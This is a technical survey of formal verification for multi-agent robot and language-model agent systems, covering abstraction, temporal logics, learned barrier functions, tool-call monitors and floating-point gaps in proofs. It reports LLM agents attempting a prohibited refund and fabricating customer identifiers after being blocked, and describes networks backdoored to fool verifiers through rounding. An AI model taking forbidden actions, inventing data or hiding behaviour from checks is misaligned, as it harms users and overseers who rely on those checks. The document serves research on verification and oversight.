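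*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) measured the growth in states and the savings from abstraction on a simplified model of Estonian elections. The model contains voters, an election authority and a coercer. The property checked is that a voter can escape punishment only by abstaining, as the coercer demands. With one candidate, the models had the following numbers of states.

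| Voters | Full model | Smallest abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 39 |
| 2 | 5,500 | 470 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 5,300 |
| 4 | 13 million | 58,000 |
| 5 | Out of memory | 620,000 |
| 7 | Out of memory | 64 million |

Each extra voter multiplied the size of the full model by about 49 and that of the abstract model by about 11. Abstraction therefore allowed three more voters, but the model still grew exponentially. Another of the three abstractions saved nothing in this test. Abstraction works best when the removed variables have little to do with the property or with the remaining variables. Kim and colleagues see no easy way to choose which variables to remove automatically and suggest asking someone who knows the system.

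### Proofs that rely on each other's promises

Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the joint model at all. Suppose robots A and B pass each other in a wide hall, and each promises to keep its centre at least 0.5 m on its own side of the middle line. If both keep their promises, their centres are always at least 1 m apart. But neither promise is unconditional, because a robot may swerve across the line if the other comes towards it. The engineers therefore prove two conditional statements:

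- If B has kept its promise at every step up to t, A keeps its promise at step t + 1.
- If A has kept its promise at every step up to t, B keeps its promise at step t + 1.

This reasoning isn't circular, because both robots start on their own sides and so both promises hold at step 0. The two statements then imply that the promises hold at step 1, step 2 and every later step.

The argument holds only if the promises are true at the start and there is a one-step delay. Without the delay, A's proof would rely on B's promise at the same step, and B's on A's. Both robots could then cross the line together at step 5 without contradicting either proof, because both assumptions would have failed. Real controllers usually provide the delay, since a command can depend only on what the robot has already observed.

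The promises also have to be safety properties, because the proof works by ruling out a first moment of violation. Suppose A promises to go through a doorway eventually if B does, and B promises the same about A. Both can wait forever without breaking either promise. A liveness proof needs an extra condition, such as a rule that A goes first.

The method saves work because a verifier can check A's network against every behavior that B's guarantee allows, without including B's network. Ten different robots need ten checks, while identical robots in identical roles need only one. It is hard to find guarantees that are strong enough to imply safety but weak enough for the robots to meet.

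### Teams of unknown size

A warehouse operator may buy more robots after the system has been verified. Parameterised verification is the problem of deciding whether a property holds for every team size. Checking a few small teams can't establish this. For example, in a room with three charging bays, teams of up to three robots never have to queue, but a fourth robot may have to wait.

A cutoff is a team size such that if a property holds for all teams up to that size, it holds for all larger ones. If robots ignored each other completely, the cutoff for collisions would be two, because any two robots that collide in a large team would also collide without the others. When robots react to each other, a third robot might cause two others to collide, so the cutoff depends on how the robots interact, and there may not be one.

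Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable, even if each agent has only finitely many states. To see why, suppose each robot in a row stores one cell of a computer's memory, so that n robots can run a program that needs at most n cells. A program that finishes uses finitely many cells, so a large enough team can run it to the end and raise a flag. So the program never finishes exactly when no team ever raises the flag.

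Positive results hold only for restricted systems. Kouvaros and Lomuscio found cutoffs for swarms of identical robots that interact in limited ways. In 2024, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell extended parameterised verification to agents that perceive through a neural network but choose actions with an ordinary program. Their method covers properties with a time limit.

### What can a coalition enforce?

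An LTL formula has to hold on every path, which suits trained controllers because their policies are already fixed. But engineers may want to know what one group of agents can achieve whatever the others do, either because they are still designing a controller or because some agents are people or rivals. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses this with the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, which means that the agents in coalition A have a joint strategy that makes φ true on every path that can result from it.

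Suppose the only door to the loading dock is wide enough for one robot, and a cleaning robot can park in it.

| Formula | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
| ◇ dock | The delivery robot reaches the dock on every path | No, it could stay at its charger |
| ⟨⟨delivery⟩⟩ ◇ dock | It can reach the dock whatever the cleaner does | No, the cleaner can block the door |
| ⟨⟨delivery, cleaner⟩⟩ ◇ dock | Together they can get it to the dock | Yes |
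| ⟨⟨cleaner⟩⟩ □ ¬dock | The cleaner can keep it out forever | Yes |

If every agent can see the whole state and the number of states is finite, a program can check such formulas by working backwards. For the formula in the third row, it starts with the set of states in which the delivery robot is at the dock. It then adds every state from which the coalition can force the next state into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The formula is true if the final set contains the starting state.

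### Why private information makes the problem undecidable

Real robots see only part of the state, so a strategy must choose the same action in situations that look the same to the robot. A strategy with perfect recall can use everything the robot has observed so far. If two robots with different private observations and perfect recall cooperate against an opponent, whether they can enforce a given property is undecidable, even in a finite model.

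The proof turns a computer program into a game. An opponent sends each robot private signals. After its nth signal, a robot has to recite, symbol by symbol, the complete memory of the program after n steps. A referee makes three checks:

1. After its first signal, each robot must recite the program's memory after one step.
2. If both robots have received the same number of signals, their recitations must match.
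3. If one robot is a signal ahead, its recitation must follow from the other's by one step of the program.

The robots lose if a check fails or if either one recites the memory of a finished program. Neither robot can tell how many signals the other has received, so they can't coordinate a false recitation. To pass every possible check, they have to recite the real run, so they can win exactly when the program never finishes. The robots have to count signals without limit, but the referee needs only a small, fixed amount of memory, because it compares the recitations as they happen and stops checking if the robots get further apart.

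With one robot in the coalition, the problem is decidable, because a verifier can track the set of states consistent with the robot's observations. Limiting memory also helps, because it leaves a finite number of strategies to search, though that number can be large. A robot with no memory, 10 possible observations and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ strategies, or about a million, and two such robots have about a trillion pairs of strategies.

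### Tools for strategies

MCMAS, a model checker from Imperial College London, handles formulas about time, strategies and knowledge, such as "robot A knows that the dock is free". It stores sets of states as compact decision diagrams instead of listing them. *SMT4STECTL* (Niewiadomski, Przychodzki and colleagues, 2026) compares several tools and reports that MCMAS doesn't support real-time constraints. It also lists STV as a tool for strategies under private information, and the extension STV+FLY as one that constructs a strategy while exploring the model.

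SMT4STECTL, a tool from Niewiadomski and colleagues, can also design the agents. In their example, two drones have to reach a target before a deadline, observe it for a minimum time and return before their fuel runs out. The tool filled in the drones' possible moves and the time limits, and the experiments covered two to five agents. It gives the drones memoryless strategies, which keeps the search finite within chosen bounds. The logic is weaker than the word "strategy" suggests, because it only requires that some run under the strategy succeeds, so a drone that might crash on another run could satisfy such a formula.

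These tools require finite models or automata with clocks, so an engineer would first have to replace a neural network with an abstraction. Marta Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford includes the network itself in its game models. The network converts a continuous state into one of finitely many observations, such as "pedestrian about to cross", and a strategy chooses the action. For a ReLU network, the states that produce one observation form finitely many flat-sided regions, so a program can calculate the value of the game region by region.

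The group has applied this to a car meeting a pedestrian and to a pursuer chasing an evader. In its games with private information, one side sees only its network's output while the other sees the whole state. These games therefore don't have the two separately informed partners used in the undecidability proof. Assuming that an opponent sees the whole state is also cautious. The results are approximate expected rewards, so they don't prove that a temporal formula holds on every path.

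### Barriers learned with eight agents

For large teams, researchers have mostly trained neural barrier functions. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give each agent a barrier hᵢ that depends only on its own state and the neighbours it observes. The barrier must satisfy the same inequality as a single robot's, but hᵢ also changes when the neighbours move. If every agent starts with hᵢ ≥ 0 and the inequality always holds for every agent, no two agents collide. Qin and colleagues call this a "contract among agents". It is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, so it does not rule out collisions with an agent that ignores the contract.

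Their network processes each neighbour separately and keeps the largest value of each feature, so it accepts any number of neighbours in any order. This let them train with 8 agents and test with up to 1,024. In the ground-robot tasks, they enlarged the area as they added agents, so crowding stayed about the same.

Qin and colleagues trained the barrier but did not prove that it meets the required conditions everywhere. They say they can't guarantee complete safety, because a network that meets the conditions on all its training samples may violate them elsewhere. Their safety rate is an average over agents and time, so at a rate of 99%, a team of 1,024 would have, on average, about ten agents too close to another at any moment.

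Later work strengthened the theorem. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) models agents as nodes in a graph, linked to their neighbours, and proves that a valid barrier keeps a team of a given size safe. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, extend the proof to teams of any size. This result would serve the same purpose as a cutoff, but only for a barrier that meets its conditions in every state, and they describe their trained network as a "candidate". *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) points out that neither Qin and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues verified their learned barriers, so the evidence for larger teams is experimental.

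That evidence is fairly strong for simple dynamics. After training with 8 agents and 8 obstacles, GCBF+ had a success rate above 98% with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles. Zhang and colleagues report success rates above 55% with more complicated, nonlinear dynamics, compared with less than 10% for the 2023 version. They also had up to eight real drones swap places without colliding.

Zhang and colleagues added agents to a fixed area of open space, making it over 100 times as crowded. GCBF+ stayed safer than the other methods, but fewer agents reached their goals. Zhang and colleagues suggest deadlock as a reason, since the controller that steers agents towards their goals can't resolve it. A competing reinforcement learning method got nearly all its agents to their goals but was much less safe.

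Proving one of these barriers valid would be hard even with the theorem for any team size. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) assumes that only agents within a fixed radius affect an agent's safety, which limits the proof to one neighbourhood. But Qin and colleagues use a radius of ten times the safe distance. Several hundred ground robots could fit in that circle while staying a safe distance apart, and with a position and velocity for each, the verifier would have to handle more than a thousand inputs. A shorter radius would reduce that number, but it would have to leave the robots enough room to stop in time.

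The theorem also assumes that every agent runs the same policy. People don't run the robot's policy, so a robot among them still needs a bound on their movements, which again raises the problem that people react to the robot.

### Writing requirements for a team

LTL can describe a fixed team, but the formulas quickly become long. Suppose at most four of ten robots are allowed in area A at once. Without extra variables, an LTL formula needs a separate condition for each of the 252 possible groups of five, requiring at least one member to be elsewhere. With 100 robots and the same limit, there are about 75 million such groups.

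In *Multi-Agent Coordination Subject to Counting Constraints*, Sahin, Ozay and Tripakis use counting LTL for planning. In this logic, [φ, m] means that at least m agents satisfy φ. The limit on area A becomes ¬[a, 5], where a means that a robot is in A. For a team of N robots, [□◇c, N] means that every robot keeps returning to its charger. Sahin and colleagues report that an earlier planning method for this logic handled hundreds of agents.

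Requirements that count agents are sensitive to timing. Suppose at least one robot must always be at the front desk, and robot A leaves just as robot B is due to arrive. If B is one step late, the desk is empty. Sahin and colleagues therefore also look for plans that work despite such delays.

*Teaming Linear Temporal Logic* adds operators for separate teams, for one agent that must do a whole task, and for rules that apply to every agent. Fawcett and Konidaris (2026) used it to check a shop's break schedule. With six cashiers, the formula □4w requires at least four to be working at all times. The first schedule failed because three cashiers wanted the same break, and a revised one passed. The language translates into ordinary LTL, so formulas are easier to write but no easier to verify. The researchers could generate controllers for up to eight robots before the computing time became prohibitive.

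Some requirements concern the connections between agents. In *Sampling-Based Multi-Agent Path Planning Guided by Spatio-Temporal Logic Mission Objectives*, Kudalkar, Ponguluri and colleagues give the example of a drone that finds a survivor near a wildfire and must have a radio link to the base in at most two hops, with every drone in the chain outside the fire. Their spatio-temporal logic has a "reach" operator for this, and they say that LTL and STL cannot express the requirement because neither has a notion of path length through a changing network. That seems too strong for a fixed team, since an LTL formula could list every possible chain if its basic statements included "drones 3 and 7 are in range". The list would get long and would have to change whenever a drone joined.

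Kudalkar and colleagues tested four requirements in simulation. For three drones, translating a requirement into constraints took 4 to 5 seconds. For ten drones, translation took 80 to 276 seconds, and solving the constraints took another 1 to 16 seconds. The planner searches only routes through about 100 sampled positions. Any plan it finds satisfies the formula in the model, but if it finds none, a plan may still exist along other routes.

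## Can teams of language-model agents be verified?

Suppose a company uses three agents, each built on a large language model, to process invoices. One reads each invoice, another approves or rejects it, and a third pays it. The company's rule is "no payment before approval". To prove that the agents follow this rule, the methods of Hosseini and colleagues would need an exact encoding of all three networks, which are far too large for current verifiers.

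Researchers therefore verify the plan that the agents propose, the protocol for their messages, or the trace of their tool calls, rather than the network itself. A tool call is a structured request to run a program, such as one that sends a payment. Researchers treat the language model as a component that may output anything. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, 15 check before the agents act, 8 while they act, and 6 afterwards, while the other 9 have no defined time for checking.

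### From English to a formula

Write a for an approval and p for a payment, and suppose that only one event happens at a time. The obvious translation of the rule is ¬p U a, "no payment until approval". But "until" requires an approval, so the formula is false if the approver rejects the invoice and nobody pays. The "release" formula a R ¬p avoids this problem. It still allows any number of payments after a single approval. If each payment needs its own, the rule becomes

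(a R ¬p) ∧ □(p → ○(a R ¬p))

where the arrow means "if … then". The table applies all three formulas to four short logs, assuming that nothing else ever happens.

| Events in order | ¬p U a | a R ¬p | One approval per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, payment | True | True | True |
| Payment, approval | False | False | False |
| Rejection | False | True | True |
| Approval, payment, payment | True | True | False |

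All three are valid LTL, so a syntax check can't identify the right one. Language models produce valid formulas much more often than correct ones. In tests of the translator *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the formulas were well-formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes tools that raised the share of valid formulas from a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share with the correct meaning rose only from 7.1% to about 40%. Dantas and colleagues cite 44.4% to 86.1% for an interactive translator, depending on how it resolves ambiguities.

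A translator also has to connect the word "approval" to the right event in the company's software. It might pick the call that requests an approval instead of the one that grants it. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that existing systems handle the logic reliably but do poorly at this step. *GinSign* (2025) reports that an earlier program, Lang2LTL, got the logic right in every case, but when the events also had to match, its accuracy fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for a warehouse.

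These results come from different tests, many of them on models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't give an error rate for current models. According to *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), translation also succeeds less often as formulas get larger and their temporal operators more deeply nested, while the length of the English text has a less consistent effect. The payment rule should be among the easier ones to translate.

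Human review finds some of the remaining errors. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated 956 formulas for 200 tasks and revised 128 of them after spot checks, mostly because they were too strict. The "until" version of the payment rule is also too strict.

### Checking a plan before anyone acts

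A model checker searches all runs of a model for one that violates the formula. A plan that is a fixed list of steps has only one run to check, but a team's plan usually has many because its agents can act in different orders.

Suppose the first agent sends each invoice to the approver and the payer at the same time, and the payer has instructions to pay unless an objection arrives within an hour. If the approver takes longer than an hour, the payer pays before the invoice is approved, even though every agent has followed its instructions. A model checker would return this run as a counterexample, and the engineers could then make the payer wait for an approval. The check covers every order of events in the model, but not what happens if an agent departs from the plan.

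Dantas and colleagues report that AgentProof, a checker for workflows drawn as graphs, found that 55% of 18 workflows failed a policy on human approval. It takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but it needs a workflow fixed in advance, and most deployed agents plan as they go. In another study they cite, GPT-5 translated plans into models for a model checker. The resulting verdicts had an F1 score of 96.3%, a measure that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, but nobody had established that the models matched the plans. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues found only two verification studies of multi-agent systems, and they criticise both for reducing the team to a single-threaded model, which could miss timing problems like the slow approver.

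In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin combine language models with LTL to plan missions for farm robots. A farmer describes the mission in English. One agent running Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan, and another writes an LTL formula without seeing it. A program generates example runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the farmer's request. If they do, the model checker SPIN checks the plan against the formula. Errors go back to the agents for another attempt, up to ten times per mission.

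The researchers tried 14 missions five times each. Eleven succeeded every time, one succeeded four times and two succeeded only twice, which makes 63 successes in 70 attempts.

The example runs help catch formulas that allow too much. For the invoices, the owner would notice the problem on seeing a run with two payments after one approval. But the examples can't directly reveal a formula that forbids too much. The "until" version rules out the harmless run in which the approver rejects the invoice, so that run would never appear among the examples.

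### Monitoring an unfinished run

A monitor reads events as they happen and evaluates the formula on the trace so far. Since the run isn't over, the monitor needs three possible verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Once a verdict is true or false, it never changes.

| Requirement | Can the verdict become false? | Can it become true? |
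|---|---|---|
| Never pay a blocked supplier | Yes, at the first such payment | No |
| Eventually file the tax return | No | Yes, on filing |
| No payment before the first approval | Yes, at a payment without one | Yes, at the first approval |
| One approval per payment | Yes, at a payment without one | No |
| Audit the accounts again and again | No | No |

The last requirement has the same form as the charger requirement. No finite recording can show whether such a requirement is met, so a monitor can't check it. If the owner instead requires an audit at least every 30 days, the monitor can report a violation on the day the deadline passes.

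Under LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL, a completed task's trace either satisfies the formula or violates it. "Always" means at every step through the last, and "eventually" means at one or more of those steps. "Next" is false at the last step because no step follows it.

This can change the result for a formula written for infinite paths. Under LTLf, the one-approval-per-payment formula is false for the log "approval, payment", because the formula requires a step after the payment and the payment is the last event. Engineers avoid this with a "weak next" operator, which is true at the last step.

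Fu and colleagues use a different convention so that they can check finished runs with an ordinary model checker, nuXmv. They turn each recorded run into a model with a single path and one state per event, then add a final state that repeats forever and in which no event happens.

The conventions can give different verdicts on the same log. Suppose the last event is an audit, and the requirement is "audit again and again". The three-valued verdict is inconclusive. Under LTLf the requirement is true, because the last step is an audit. In the model of Fu and colleagues it is false, because no audit happens in the repeating state. A report that a team "passed" such a requirement therefore means little unless it includes the convention used.

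### Blocking a call before it runs

A monitor can also prevent violations if it checks each tool call before the call runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that does this. Engineers write rules about the order of calls, including conditions on their contents. A rule for the invoices could require every payment to come after a successful approval for the same invoice and amount. When the language model proposes a call, a solver checks whether adding it to the trace would break a rule. If so, Agent-C has the model generate a different call.

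Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In one case, a customer asked for a refund to an account other than the one used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, which its instructions prohibited, and Agent-C blocked it.

| Model | Followed the rules, alone | With Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, alone | With Agent-C |
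|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The design should produce the 100% figure, but the rise in completed tasks is more informative because blocking calls could easily have left the agents stuck.

That did happen in another study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, which used two smaller open-weight models on the same family of benchmarks. The monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents often made up customer identifiers and tried again. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study, and they rate the evidence for 100% compliance equally low. Agent-C generates a permitted alternative, which may explain part of the difference. With the open-weight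 model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the share of shop tasks completed within the rules from 25.5% to 53.3%.

These are tests of single agents. Dantas and colleagues compare seven verification and enforcement systems, and only AgentProof addresses, in part, interactions between agents.

### Checking messages in a negotiation

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), a monitor intercepts each message between the agents and checks it against protocol invariants, which are conditions every message must meet. For example, each offer must have the next turn number, the two sides together can't claim more of any good than there is, and nobody can change the deadline. If a message breaks a rule, the monitor returns it to its sender. This takes far less computation than exploring every state the negotiation could reach, but it proves nothing about the negotiation's outcome.

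In the main experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite preferences. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields 400 points in total, and an equal split yields 300. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each of two Llama models. The last two columns cover only the trials that the program counted as agreements.

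| Model | Condition | Reached agreement | Mean share of the best total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| | Protocol | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| | Protocol with monitor | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| | Protocol | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| | Protocol with monitor | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

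The protocol's advantage in reaching agreement is smaller than it looks. The researchers read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreement, which their program had not recognised. They consider the lower variation with the monitor their most robust result. The drop is clear for the smaller model, but with 30 trials the small drop for Llama 4 Scout could easily be due to chance.

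The second experiment was a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, bidding one's true value is always a best strategy. In all 30 trials with each model, the item went to the agent that valued it most. With Llama 4 Scout, that agent bid its true value of 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so in only one of the 30 trials, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The untruthful bids were harmless against a rival who valued the item at 65, but a bid of 75 would lose to a rival who bid 80. The monitor could not have detected them, because an agent's true value is private and no message contains it.

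In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs within six rounds. Only 1 of 24 trials succeeded. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute the low success rate to the task's difficulty and possibly a flaw in their setup. Message rules can block invalid agreements, but they can't guarantee that the agents will reach a valid one.

### How much does a verified protocol guarantee?

A verified protocol can limit unverified agents, much as a proved monitor limits an unproved planner in the Simplex architecture. If the payment service accepts only calls that have passed the monitor, no payment precedes its approval, whatever the language models output. This guarantee holds even if the model changes or a prompt is badly written. It also avoids the growth in joint states that limits other methods for teams, because the monitor only has to track which invoices have an unused approval, however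 many agents there are.

The monitor must check a payment and use up its approval in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two agents submit a payment for the same invoice at the same moment, the monitor could check both before recording either, and let both through on one approval.

The case against relying on such a protocol is that it constrains only the events named in the formula. A farmer in Zuzuárregui and Carpin's study asked the robot to plant 300 feet of seeds in a row. His field measured about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have had to leave it. The language model was given these dimensions, but the verification covered the sequence of actions and not the boundary. A mission matching this request had a 100% success rate. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission.

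A named event can also happen without appearing in the log. If an agent runs a script called "update ledger" and the script sends a payment, the log may show only that the script ran. Fu and colleagues therefore also record the parts of the computer's state that their formulas mention. When they relied on tool-call logs alone, the security verdict changed in 47% of 800 adversarial test runs.

Both positions are right about the invoice team. The owner can strengthen the guarantee by sending every payment through one service and tying each approval to a payee and an amount. But the approver is also a language model, and if it approves a fraudulent invoice, the resulting payment still satisfies the formula.

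## What can a correct proof still miss?

A proof about a robot can have gaps like the payment monitor's. The proof covers a mathematical model of the robot, which can differ from the real one in its arithmetic, timing, physics and sensors. The formula can also leave out something the owner wants.

### Networks that round

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and sums as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, whole numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order:

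(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to attack verifiers. They found inputs that refuted a complete verifier's robustness claims, and they built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting rounding in a verifier's mixed-integer solver. The verifier certified the network as robust, although a trigger input could change the network's output.

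A later attack needs no special input, because the computer that runs the network triggers it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above and switches the network between right and wrong answers. With one version of the neuron, a handwritten-digit classifier was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another version depended on the order of addition. On the same graphics processor with the same software, the classifier's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time instead of one.

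Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers. All ten detected the easiest of three backdoors triggered by the order of operations, but missed the hardest, as well as a backdoor triggered by precision. The precision backdoor did activate, but the hardest order-based one never did in the eight environments they tried, so it shows only a possible failure. Simple interval bounds would be sound if they followed the exact precision and order of operations of a deterministic computer, but parallel hardware often changes the order from run to run.

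These networks came from an attacker, so they don't show how often rounding matters in a network built in good faith. Murray (2026) tested both kinds in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The certifier under test uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change with its input. The certifier's developers had formally verified it, and it computes with exact fractions, but it assumes that the network does too.

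Murray found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only for image changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search around the certified test images found none at the usual limits of 0.14 to 0.3. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave rounding errors that can exceed the margin between two classes. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet at least 24 of the 9,549 certified images had false certificates. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

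Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error to the margin it requires. With 32-bit arithmetic, this lowered the share of certified digit images from 95.74% to 95.50%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, but using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raised it to 32.95%. Rounding error is harder to bound in larger networks. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking neural computations across different devices, bounds each operation separately because its developers consider it impractical to carry the bounds through a whole deep network.

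A planner can use the same remedy. If a verifier proves that every planned point is at least 1.001 m from people, and rounding can move a point by at most 1 mm, then every computed point is at least 1 m away. Someone still has to prove the 1 mm bound, and Murray's altered classifiers show that good test accuracy is no evidence for such a bound.

### Checking the verifier

A neural network verifier can output a certificate for each proof, as nuXmv does for circuits, and a much simpler program can check it. Suppose the constraints for a network include y ≤ x + 1 and x ≤ 1, and the verifier reports that y never exceeds 2. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling x gives y ≤ 2. The certificate is the list of multipliers, here 1 and 1, and the checker only has to multiply and add. If the verifier split the problem by the signs of ReLU inputs, it outputs one such list for each branch. Isac and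 colleagues added this feature to the verifier Marabou in 2022.

The checker removes the need to trust the search, but it can only check the problem it receives. Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that neither format has a formal semantics. For example, ONNX's documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence. Two programs could therefore interpret the same file differently, and a checked proof would apply to only one interpretation.

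Sirman and colleagues verified their antibiotic controller in two parts. In Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument, they proved that the drug level stays below a safe limit for any number of doses, provided the network meets a condition on each dose. They checked that condition with Marabou and entered its answer in Rocq as an axiom, without a certificate, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation between the two programs could invalidate the whole proof.

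Marabou can't handle strict inequalities, so the translator, Vehicle, replaced them with non-strict ones, which the researchers call unsound. They rewrote the condition to avoid this, but the new version requires a dose above zero even for a patient who is exactly at the limit. The proof therefore counts any dose below a small threshold as zero.

Rocq checked the theorems in Murray's work, apart from some standard facts about matrices assumed as axioms, but the certifier that applies the theorems is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

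### Between two checks

A vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 5 m in half a second. If a verifier checks its position every half second, the vehicle can be 1.5 m in front of a 2 m wall at one check and 1.5 m behind it at the next. Both positions satisfy "never inside the wall", so the verifier misses the collision.

A bound on speed closes this gap. At any moment, the vehicle is at most a quarter of a second from the nearest check, so it is within 2.5 m of a checked position. If every checked position is more than 2.5 m from the wall, the vehicle never touches it. In general, the extra margin is vΔt/2, where v is the top speed and Δt is the time between checks. Checking every 0.05 s would reduce the margin to 0.25 m. If the obstacle can move too, its speed has to be added to v.

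The delivery robot's five-point plan needs this correction. The robot is 1.3 m from the person at time 2 and 1.5 m away at time 3. If the points are one second apart and the robot can drive at 1.1 m/s, the speed bound alone allows it to come within (1.3 + 1.5 − 1.1)/2 = 0.85 m of the person. The plan's robustness of 0.3 therefore doesn't prove that the robot stays far enough from the person between the points. If the controller also guarantees a straight path, the closest approach is about 1.28 m, and the proof holds.

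Sirman and colleagues instead use calculus to cover every moment between doses. After a dose, the drug level rises to a single peak and then falls, so they bound the level at the peak. Checking only at the next dose could miss a dangerously high level. For example, if the drug enters the blood at a rate of 1 per hour and leaves at 0.1 per hour, the level peaks after about 2.6 hours and has fallen to 43% of that peak after 12 hours.

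A proof may cover only some of the positions a vehicle passes through, and the gaps between them can be longer than the distance it travels between commands. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. The car drives at 8.94 m/s and receives a steering command every 0.2 s, so it moves 1.8 m between commands. The verifier examined one camera position for every eight commands, or about every 14 m, which gave 133 positions on one of the two roads. The bounds cover a range of weather at each position, but no images from the road in between.

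### Curves replaced by straight lines

Hosseini and colleagues replace a pendulum's sines and cosines with line segments, which introduces a small error. A segment that joins two points on the sine curve 0.2 radians apart differs from the curve by at most 0.2²/8 = 0.005. A sound model allows the sine to take any value within 0.005 of the segment, much as the robot's model allows any wheel slip up to 5 cm.

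The verifier then has to carry this error from step to step. Suppose gravity accelerates the pendulum by 10·sin θ, where θ is its angle from upright in radians. An error of 0.005 in the sine becomes an error of 0.05 in the acceleration. If an uncontrolled pendulum starts exactly upright, that error can tip it by about 0.05 radians after one second and by more than 1 radian after two. In a model without the error term, it could stay upright forever. A good controller corrects such errors, but the proof can show this only if it includes them.

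Ghalan and colleagues also simplify the car's motion without giving a bound on the error, though the error is small in this case. At the largest steering error they allow, 0.84°, the simplification changes the resulting sideways movement by less than 0.1% on a straight road and by about 2% on the tightest corner, which has a radius of 22 m.

The assumption that a steering error lasts 1.85 seconds matters more, because it determines how much error the car can tolerate. The researchers fitted this figure to when test laps on the first road began to leave the lane, then used it unchanged on the second. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of this time, so if an error could last 2.5 seconds, the tolerance would fall by 45%. The verifier proves a bound on the steering, but the conclusion that the car stays in its lane also relies on this fitted time.

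### What is in the picture?

Every proof about the delivery robot assumes that the robot locates people correctly. It does this with a camera, but nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Researchers work around this problem in three ways.

**Sensor models.** A verifier can include a camera in the system if it has a model of the images the camera produces. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, train a network to compress driving images into a few latent variables and reconstruct them. They attach the reconstructing half to the steering network and verify the combined network over regions of latent variables, much as certified guidance verifies a planner over boxes of latent inputs. The proof covers only images that the reconstructing half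 can produce, which may not include, for example, a person in an unusual costume.

Ghalan and colleagues use a simpler model. They take a clear image and a foggy, dark or low-sun image from the same simulated position, and verify every blend of the two:

x(s) = clear + s·(degraded − clear), for s from 0 to 1

Blending a clear image with a fully fogged one reduces thousands of pixels to one unknown number, but it doesn't quite model thinner fog. If full fog lets through 1% of the light from a distant sign, fog of half the density would let through 10%, whereas an equal blend of the two images keeps about half of the sign's brightness.

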